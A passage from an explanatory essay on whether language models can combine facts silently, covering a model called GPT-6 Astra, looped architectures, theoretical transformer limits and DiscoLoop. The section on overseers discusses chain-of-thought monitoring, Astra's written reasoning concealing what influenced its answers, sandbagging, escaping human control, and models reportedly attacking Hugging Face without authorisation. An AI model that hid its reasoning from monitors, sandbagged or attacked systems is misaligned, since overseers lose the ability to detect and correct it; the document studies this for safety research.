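These results are good evidence that Astra is better than Sol at this kind of question, since it did at least as well on all 24, but weaker evidence for a limit of four or five hops. Running one question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, not how it would do on others. All four versions of the chain share an answer, and few surnames have more than a dozen letters, so a model that favours the right element would have an advantage. This could inflate the scores, though it can't explain why accuracy rose as the chain became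 shorter. Redwood's questions are less vulnerable to this problem, and running them on Astra would also allow a direct comparison with Gemini 3 Pro.

Astra still got some longer questions right. One asks for a famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as a grain. Astra answered correctly every time, whether the question identified the grain as the source of sake or started from the flag of the country whose national drink is sake. Sol scored 0% on the first version and 5% on the second. Neither model ever decoded a short cipher message from a single worked example.

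Astra has followed much longer chains when the prompt supplied the facts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on Think Fast, a set of tasks published in June 2026 that models must do without chain of thought. In one of them, N-hop lookup, the model follows a chain through facts given in the prompt. Astra solved all 1,000 problems, with chains of up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 63%. In an earlier Redwood test that also put the facts in the prompt, as tables, Opus 4.5 had perfect scores on two and three hops and more than 75% on four when the problem was repeated.

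Astra's score on that task was already perfect without filler, but 500 filler tokens raised its accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. On another benchmark, ten filler tokens lowered its accuracy by 14 percentage points. Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens in any of the roughly 71,000 replies in these tests. Filler can therefore still help a much stronger model, though not on every task.

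### Is Astra a looped model?

Subramani suggests that Astra may have improved because of looping, which would pass its hidden states through some of the same layers more than once. But OpenAI has not published an architecture description that would confirm this.

The claim comes from The Information, a technology publication, which reported it two days before the release, based on inside information. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*, presents looping as a fact and credits that report. He also writes that OpenAI researchers responded that they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If that paraphrase is accurate, the researchers came close to confirming the claim. However, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* attributes the point about limiting looping to The Information's own article.

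The same piece quotes the reply of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that Astra's computational depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This neither confirms nor denies looping, since it would also fit a model with more ordinary layers, as Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the architecture of language models, points out. Raschka still thinks it highly likely that Astra loops. The published figure of three to four loops is a guess based on Pachocki's statement.

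If Astra does loop, there is a reason why even one extra pass could matter. Suppose that a model stores each fact in one randomly chosen layer and that a lookup takes only that layer. In a single pass, a chain of $k$ facts works only if they lie in ascending order. With two passes through the same layers, the chain may go back down once. Ignoring ties, the probabilities are

$$P_{\text{one pass}} = \frac{1}{k!}, \qquad P_{\text{two passes}} = \frac{2^k - k}{k!}.$$

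| Facts in the chain | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% |

An ordinary model with twice as many layers would have the same total depth as the looped one, but it would stay in the first column unless it used the extra layers to store more copies of facts. A model whose depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's could therefore still make many more hops. Subramani adds that a loop can pass back far more information than a written token can.

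The calculation shows only that the idea is plausible. Layer order did not explain why models failed with the invented couples, and The Information's claim concerns only part of Astra's network. Small looped models do combine facts better than ordinary ones, but Astra and Sol probably differ in much more than looping. Raschka credits Astra's general performance mainly to better training methods and data. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the gain in silent reasoning to a more intelligent model rather than to recurrence. He objects that this doesn't explain what allows the extra lookups. OpenAI could test his hypothesis by training two models that differ only in whether they loop and giving both the same multi-hop questions.

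### Can overseers still rely on written reasoning?

OpenAI monitors its agents partly by reading their chain of thought. In July 2026, several of its models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened.

Two-hop failures once seemed a reason to trust this kind of oversight. Balesni and colleagues pointed out that a model that can't complete even two steps silently would probably have to write down any complicated plan. But the strongest models can now often make two or three hops silently, and Astra can apparently make more.

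This weakens the argument but doesn't prove the opposite. Astra still fails on chains that Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could complete in under two minutes. He guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) might take no more than three hops, while escaping human control would take many. He says he doesn't know how to do these things, so the numbers are very rough.

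Trivia is a poor comparison because, as Balesni and colleagues warn, the reasoning that matters most for safety may not depend on obscure facts. For example, a model looking for a flaw in how its developers reward it may find most of the relevant information in its prompt, or may know that information much better than it knows trivia. A model's failure to connect Russ with Showing was therefore never good evidence that it could not plan silently.

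Astra can combine four or five recalled facts, but it can follow a chain of ten when the facts are in the prompt. An overseer who took the first number as its limit would underestimate it. Following such a chain is still much simpler than planning, though, because the question specifies every step.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes more direct tests of whether a monitor can learn what Astra did from its chain of thought. Astra performs a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about Astra's behaviour. For instance, the researchers might add a hint to the task and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced Astra's answer. They compare how well the monitor does when it sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything.

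Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter reasoning, which is more often empty or nearly empty and leaves out evidence that the monitor needs. Astra seems less likely to write out its reasoning and less dependent on doing so. When it wrote more, most of the difference disappeared, but in two sets of tests its reasoning still revealed less than Sol's at the same length. In one of them, a change to the task affected Astra's answers, but its written reasoning justified them on other grounds, which made the influence hard to detect. Monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

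The decline is consistent with a model that can do more without writing it out, but these tests don't show that multi-hop ability or looping caused it. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

If looping turns out to matter, developers could quickly increase silent reasoning by adding passes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research notes that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model whose adjustable depth OpenAI has set low for now. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* considers a looped model no more worrying than an ordinary one of equal depth, but notes that developers might be able to add passes after training, which they can't do with ordinary layers.

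OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning for a task inside ordinary-looking text. OpenAI infers that monitors are most likely to miss misbehaviour in tasks that need little reasoning. Developers can't identify those tasks for a particular model from its score on trivia questions, so they would have to test it on realistic tasks with and without chain of thought.

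## Is the failure built into the transformer?

The claim that transformers can't combine two facts could mean that no setting of their weights would do it, or that suitable weights exist but ordinary training doesn't find them. Some researchers instead attribute the failures to the data, because they hold that ordinary transformers do learn to combine facts when the training text is suitable. Mathematical proofs can test whether suitable weights exist, but deciding between architecture and data takes training experiments.

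### What a single layer cannot do

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved a limit on what one attention layer can do. In their example, the prompt lists each person's mother and each mother's profession, and ends with a question about the profession of John's mother. If she is Helen, a doctor, the layer must produce "doctor" at the position of "John".

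The layer processes the prompt only once. When it processes the professions, it hasn't yet identified Helen as the relevant woman, so it would have to retrieve information about every woman's profession. The proof models this as a conversation between three people. Faye knows the professions, Grace knows who everyone's mother is, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace can tell Xavier as much as she likes, but Faye can't hear her, so unless Faye sends him the whole list, she may leave out the profession he needs.

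In the layer, Faye's message has a fixed size. Each of $H$ attention heads returns a weighted average, to which the list of professions contributes $d$ numbers and one more for the weighting, at $p$ bits each. A random list that assigns one of $n$ professions to each of $n$ women contains $n \log_2 n$ bits. The layer must therefore make mistakes if

$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n,$$

and its error rate, averaged over all possible lists and questions, is at least

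$$\frac{n\log_2 n - H(d+1)p}{3n\log_2 n}.$$

A layer with 32 heads that each return 128 16-bit numbers is about the size of one layer in an eight-billion-parameter model. For a layer this size, Faye's message can hold $32 \times 129 \times 16 = 66{,}048$ bits. For 10,000 women, the list contains about 132,877 bits, so the layer must get at least 17% of the questions wrong. With fewer than about 5,300 women, the theorem sets no minimum error rate.

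Peng and colleagues point out that this proof barely depends on the first hop. The same reasoning covers a prompt that lists the birthplaces of many famous people and then asks where Einstein was born, if the answer must appear at the last token. The theorem concerns a layer that must process the text without information about which fact the question will require. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the result to one layer of a state space model, which carries a running memory through the text instead of using attention.

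### Do the limits apply to deep models?

A second layer could look up Helen after the first has found her, and Peng and colleagues say that their bound breaks down with multiple layers. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first limit for several layers that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. The prompt gives $L$ functions in reverse order, so the facts for the last hop come first, where the model can't look ahead to see which of them it will need. A transformer with $L$ layers can't compose them if

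$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $n$ is now the length of the prompt in tokens.

With the layer size used above, $Hdp = 32 \times 128 \times 16 = 2^{16}$. For two functions and two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem applies only if the prompt has at least

$$\left(2^{16}\right)^{256} = 2^{4096} \approx 10^{1233}$$

tokens. No prompt will ever be that long. Chen and colleagues also show that one extra layer makes the task easy, as does chain of thought, even with a single layer. Three layers are therefore enough for two functions, and Llama 3 8B has 32.

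Peng and colleagues also argue that transformers of any fixed depth can't reliably solve certain harder problems, such as deciding whether some sequence of permitted steps leads from a start to a goal. That argument relies on a conjecture about computer memory and applies only when the number of steps grows with the length of the prompt, so it doesn't apply to two-hop questions.

The bounds are even less informative about stored facts, because they count how much information attention must carry from the part of the prompt that states the facts. If the model learned Helen's profession in training, the fact is in its weights, and an MLP can supply it without reading it from the prompt. In the conversation, Xavier would already have Faye's list. A deep model can also keep a second copy of a fact in its upper layers, and small eight-layer transformers learn to combine facts that their training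 text has chained. So transformers of ordinary depth can represent two-hop composition.

### A short question that a trillion tokens don't teach

Weights that would let a transformer combine two facts are useless if training never finds them. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* makes this point, and its test of two-hop questions is a good example. The prompt gives the birth years of three people, says that each of three others was born in the same year as someone in the first group, and asks when one person in the second group was born. The prompt is only seven sentences, or about 100 tokens, and guessing among the three years would score 33.3%.

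Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text. Some were transformers. The rest were linear models, which compress what they have read into a memory of fixed size. All of them scored within five percentage points of guessing except the eight-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. If those models worked out the answer for a share $s$ of the questions and guessed the rest, then

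$$s + \frac{1-s}{3} = 0.5,$$

which gives $s = 25\%$. Even this partial success mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the sentences.

When the prompt gave five birth years and the question asked for one of them, the transformers scored at least 99.5%, even with 500 tokens of background text. Some linear models fell to 72.5% with the same background text, so they have a retrieval problem as well. But without the background text, they also found single facts almost perfectly and still failed to follow the link from one person to another.

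The order of stored facts can't explain this failure, because the facts are in the prompt, where attention can reach them from any layer. Allen-Zhu also tried changing the architecture, using several linear designs, extra layers that mix neighbouring tokens, and hybrids of attention and linear layers, but none made two-hop answers reliable.

Training examples may be what these models lacked. In Allen-Zhu's earlier work, transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at an artificial multi-hop task when examples of it appeared throughout training. He therefore recommends adding reasoning examples early in pretraining. He suspects that fine-tuning comes too late, because models pretrained only on error-free mathematics needed about as much further training as pretraining itself to learn to correct errors. None of the 64 models was trained with such examples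 added, so their results don't test this advice.

Stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, can follow links in a prompt. Size can't fully explain this, because Balesni and colleagues also saw models succeed when both facts were in the prompt, and the smallest models they studied had about seven billion parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 15 times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's models of that size, and commercial models also receive a great deal of training after pretraining. The tests differ too much to show which of these made the difference.

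### What a loop changes

For stored facts, looping is the most direct test of an architectural cause. If $f$ stands for the whole stack of layers and $\mathbf{H}^{(k)}$ for the hidden states after $k$ passes, a looped model computes

$$\mathbf{H}^{(k+1)} = f\left(\mathbf{H}^{(k)}\right).$$

If the model identifies John Lennon only in layer 20, and the fact about his spouse is stored in layer 10, the model can use that fact on the second pass through the layers. One copy of each fact can then serve for both hops.

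*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of models that run their input through the same layers up to four times. The two models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. On most benchmarks, they match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

To find the source of this advantage, Zhu and colleagues tested small models separately on storing knowledge and on using it. For storage, they trained models with one to 40 million parameters on biographies of up to 500,000 invented people. The models stored about two bits per parameter whether they made one pass or four. Looping therefore doesn't make room for more facts, though it may save the space an ordinary model needs for second copies of facts.

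The results were different for tasks that required using knowledge. In one task, models had to evaluate expressions such as $(a \times b) + c$, keeping only the remainder after division by 23, without writing any steps. The table shows accuracy on the longest expressions in each of three versions of the task.

| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, one pass | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
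| 2 layers, six passes | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, one pass | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, four passes | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers, one pass | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, two passes | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers, one pass | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

The most informative comparison is between a model that runs three layers four times and one that runs 12 layers once. Both apply 12 layers in total, and the 12-layer model could do everything the looped model does if it held four copies of the looped model's three layers. But on the longest expressions the looped model scored 92.2% and the 12-layer model scored 34.8%, so suitable weights existed for the 12-layer model and training didn't find them.

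Zhu and colleagues found a similar advantage with stored facts. They used three-hop questions about invented people, like those Yao and colleagues had used to measure how much training longer chains need. With more passes, a six-layer model needed fewer distinct training questions to answer all the new ones, and learned faster from the same questions.

They conjecture that sharing weights leaves training with far fewer possible solutions to search. They also prove that an idealised looped transformer can determine whether a chain of facts connects two entities, using a number of passes that grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length. But the proof assumes that every position can read every other, which isn't true of the models they trained, and they say it doesn't by itself explain the results.

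Adding passes to a finished model doesn't reliably improve it, either. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the smaller Ouro scored 41% after one pass, 67% after four and 64% after eight. A version of the larger model trained for written reasoning scored 50% on a mathematics competition with four passes, but only 24% with eight. These benchmarks mix knowledge with reasoning, so they don't show how well Ouro combines two stored facts.

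### Why a loop can still fail

*DiscoLoop* tests that combination directly on a small scale. Its training data describe two artificial worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The worlds share relations but no entities. The models learned all the facts in both worlds but were trained on two-hop questions about only the first, 10,000 in total. The table gives accuracy on new questions.

| Model | First world | Second world |
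|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with twice as many layers | Under 20% | About 0% |
| Plain loop, two passes | 71.1% | 8.3% |
| DiscoLoop | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The plain loop failed in the second world even though its first pass found the right bridge entity. When the hidden state from that pass was decoded as an output, it gave the bridge a probability of almost 100% in both worlds. The second pass could also recall every fact, because it used the same weights as the first. But the hidden state's cosine similarity with the bridge's input embedding was only 0.33 in the first world and 0.27 in the second, so the second pass received an input quite unlike the name embeddings it had learned to process.

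The researchers confirmed this without any retraining. Between the passes, they took the entity that the state favoured most and mixed its embedding into the state:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\text{Norm}\left(W_E\, b_{\max}\right),$$

where $b_{\max}$ is that entity and Norm rescales its embedding. With $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy in the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With $\alpha$ around 0.5, it was close to 100% in both worlds. The mixture told the model nothing it had not already worked out, so the form of the bridge must have been the main obstacle. The repair resembles a chain of thought that nobody sees, since the model's own intermediate answer goes back in as an input.

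DiscoLoop makes this step part of the architecture. After each pass except the last, it adds to every state an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model would give each token as its output. It also learned the task in English sentences such as "Finley's teacher's wife is Charlie", reaching about 95% accuracy in the second world, where the plain loop failed. On three-hop questions about the second world, DiscoLoop had substantial success, while the plain loop and the ordinary model failed completely.

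The evidence from larger models is slight. Three models with 440 million parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens, averaged 50.5% on seven standard benchmarks with DiscoLoop, 49.8% with an earlier looped design and 49.3% with a plain loop. These benchmarks don't measure two-hop recall. The symbolic task also represented each entity as a single token, but many real names need several. For those names, an average over possible next tokens might capture only the start.

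The ordinary model's poor score in the first world isn't a fixed limit. The model had only two examples of two-hop questions for each exposed fact, and the ordinary transformers of Wang and colleagues learned to answer new questions of this kind with 7.2 examples per fact. Looping reduced the number of examples the model needed.

### Architecture or data?

The best evidence for an architectural cause comes from experiments that change only the architecture. DiscoLoop removes the need for second copies of facts and puts the bridge in a form the model can read. With the same training text, accuracy on facts never chained in training rises from about zero to nearly 100%. Even Zhang and colleagues' plain loop answered most such questions.

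This account does not easily explain why ordinary transformers succeed unevenly. GPT-4o combined most of the country pairs in SOCRATES but few of the year pairs, using the same layers for both. The account could still hold if the model has second copies of facts about countries but not about years, but then something in the training data must have determined which facts it copied.

Small ordinary transformers can complete a chain using facts that training has prepared for the second hop, which supports those who blame the data. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* got an unlooped eight-layer model to combine all its isolated facts just by showing it the single facts in a second format. The kind of data still mattered. In that paper, examples that taught the model to repeat each bridge entity produced no composition without two-hop examples, although they had worked in simpler experiments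 by Lin and colleagues. Allen-Zhu's results also suggest that the data is to blame, because his models failed on a task where the location of stored facts can't matter.

The data explanation accounts poorly for the success of looped models. If a fact can't serve as a second hop because it never appeared in a chain, changing the architecture should make no difference, but it does.

These observations are compatible if the architecture determines how much the training data must cover. An ordinary transformer needs training that gives it a second copy of each fact it will use in the second hop. A looped transformer can learn to chain facts from some examples and then chain other facts the same way, provided the bridge returns in a form it can read. It still needs those examples, and the looped models in *DiscoLoop* and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments all trained on two-hop questions. The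 need for second copies is built into the ordinary transformer, but the failure to combine facts is not, because suitable training can supply the copies.

For large models, this remains an inference from small ones. Ouro's weights are public, so researchers could fine-tune it on the invented couples and ask where Russ's spouse was born. If Ouro scored above chance while an ordinary model with the same fine-tuning did not, that would suggest that the missing second copy is a large part of the two-hop curse. If Ouro failed too, they could mix the embedding of "Hay" into its state between passes, as in *DiscoLoop*. If it still couldn't give the right answer, Showing, a lack of practice in chaining facts would be the more likely cause.
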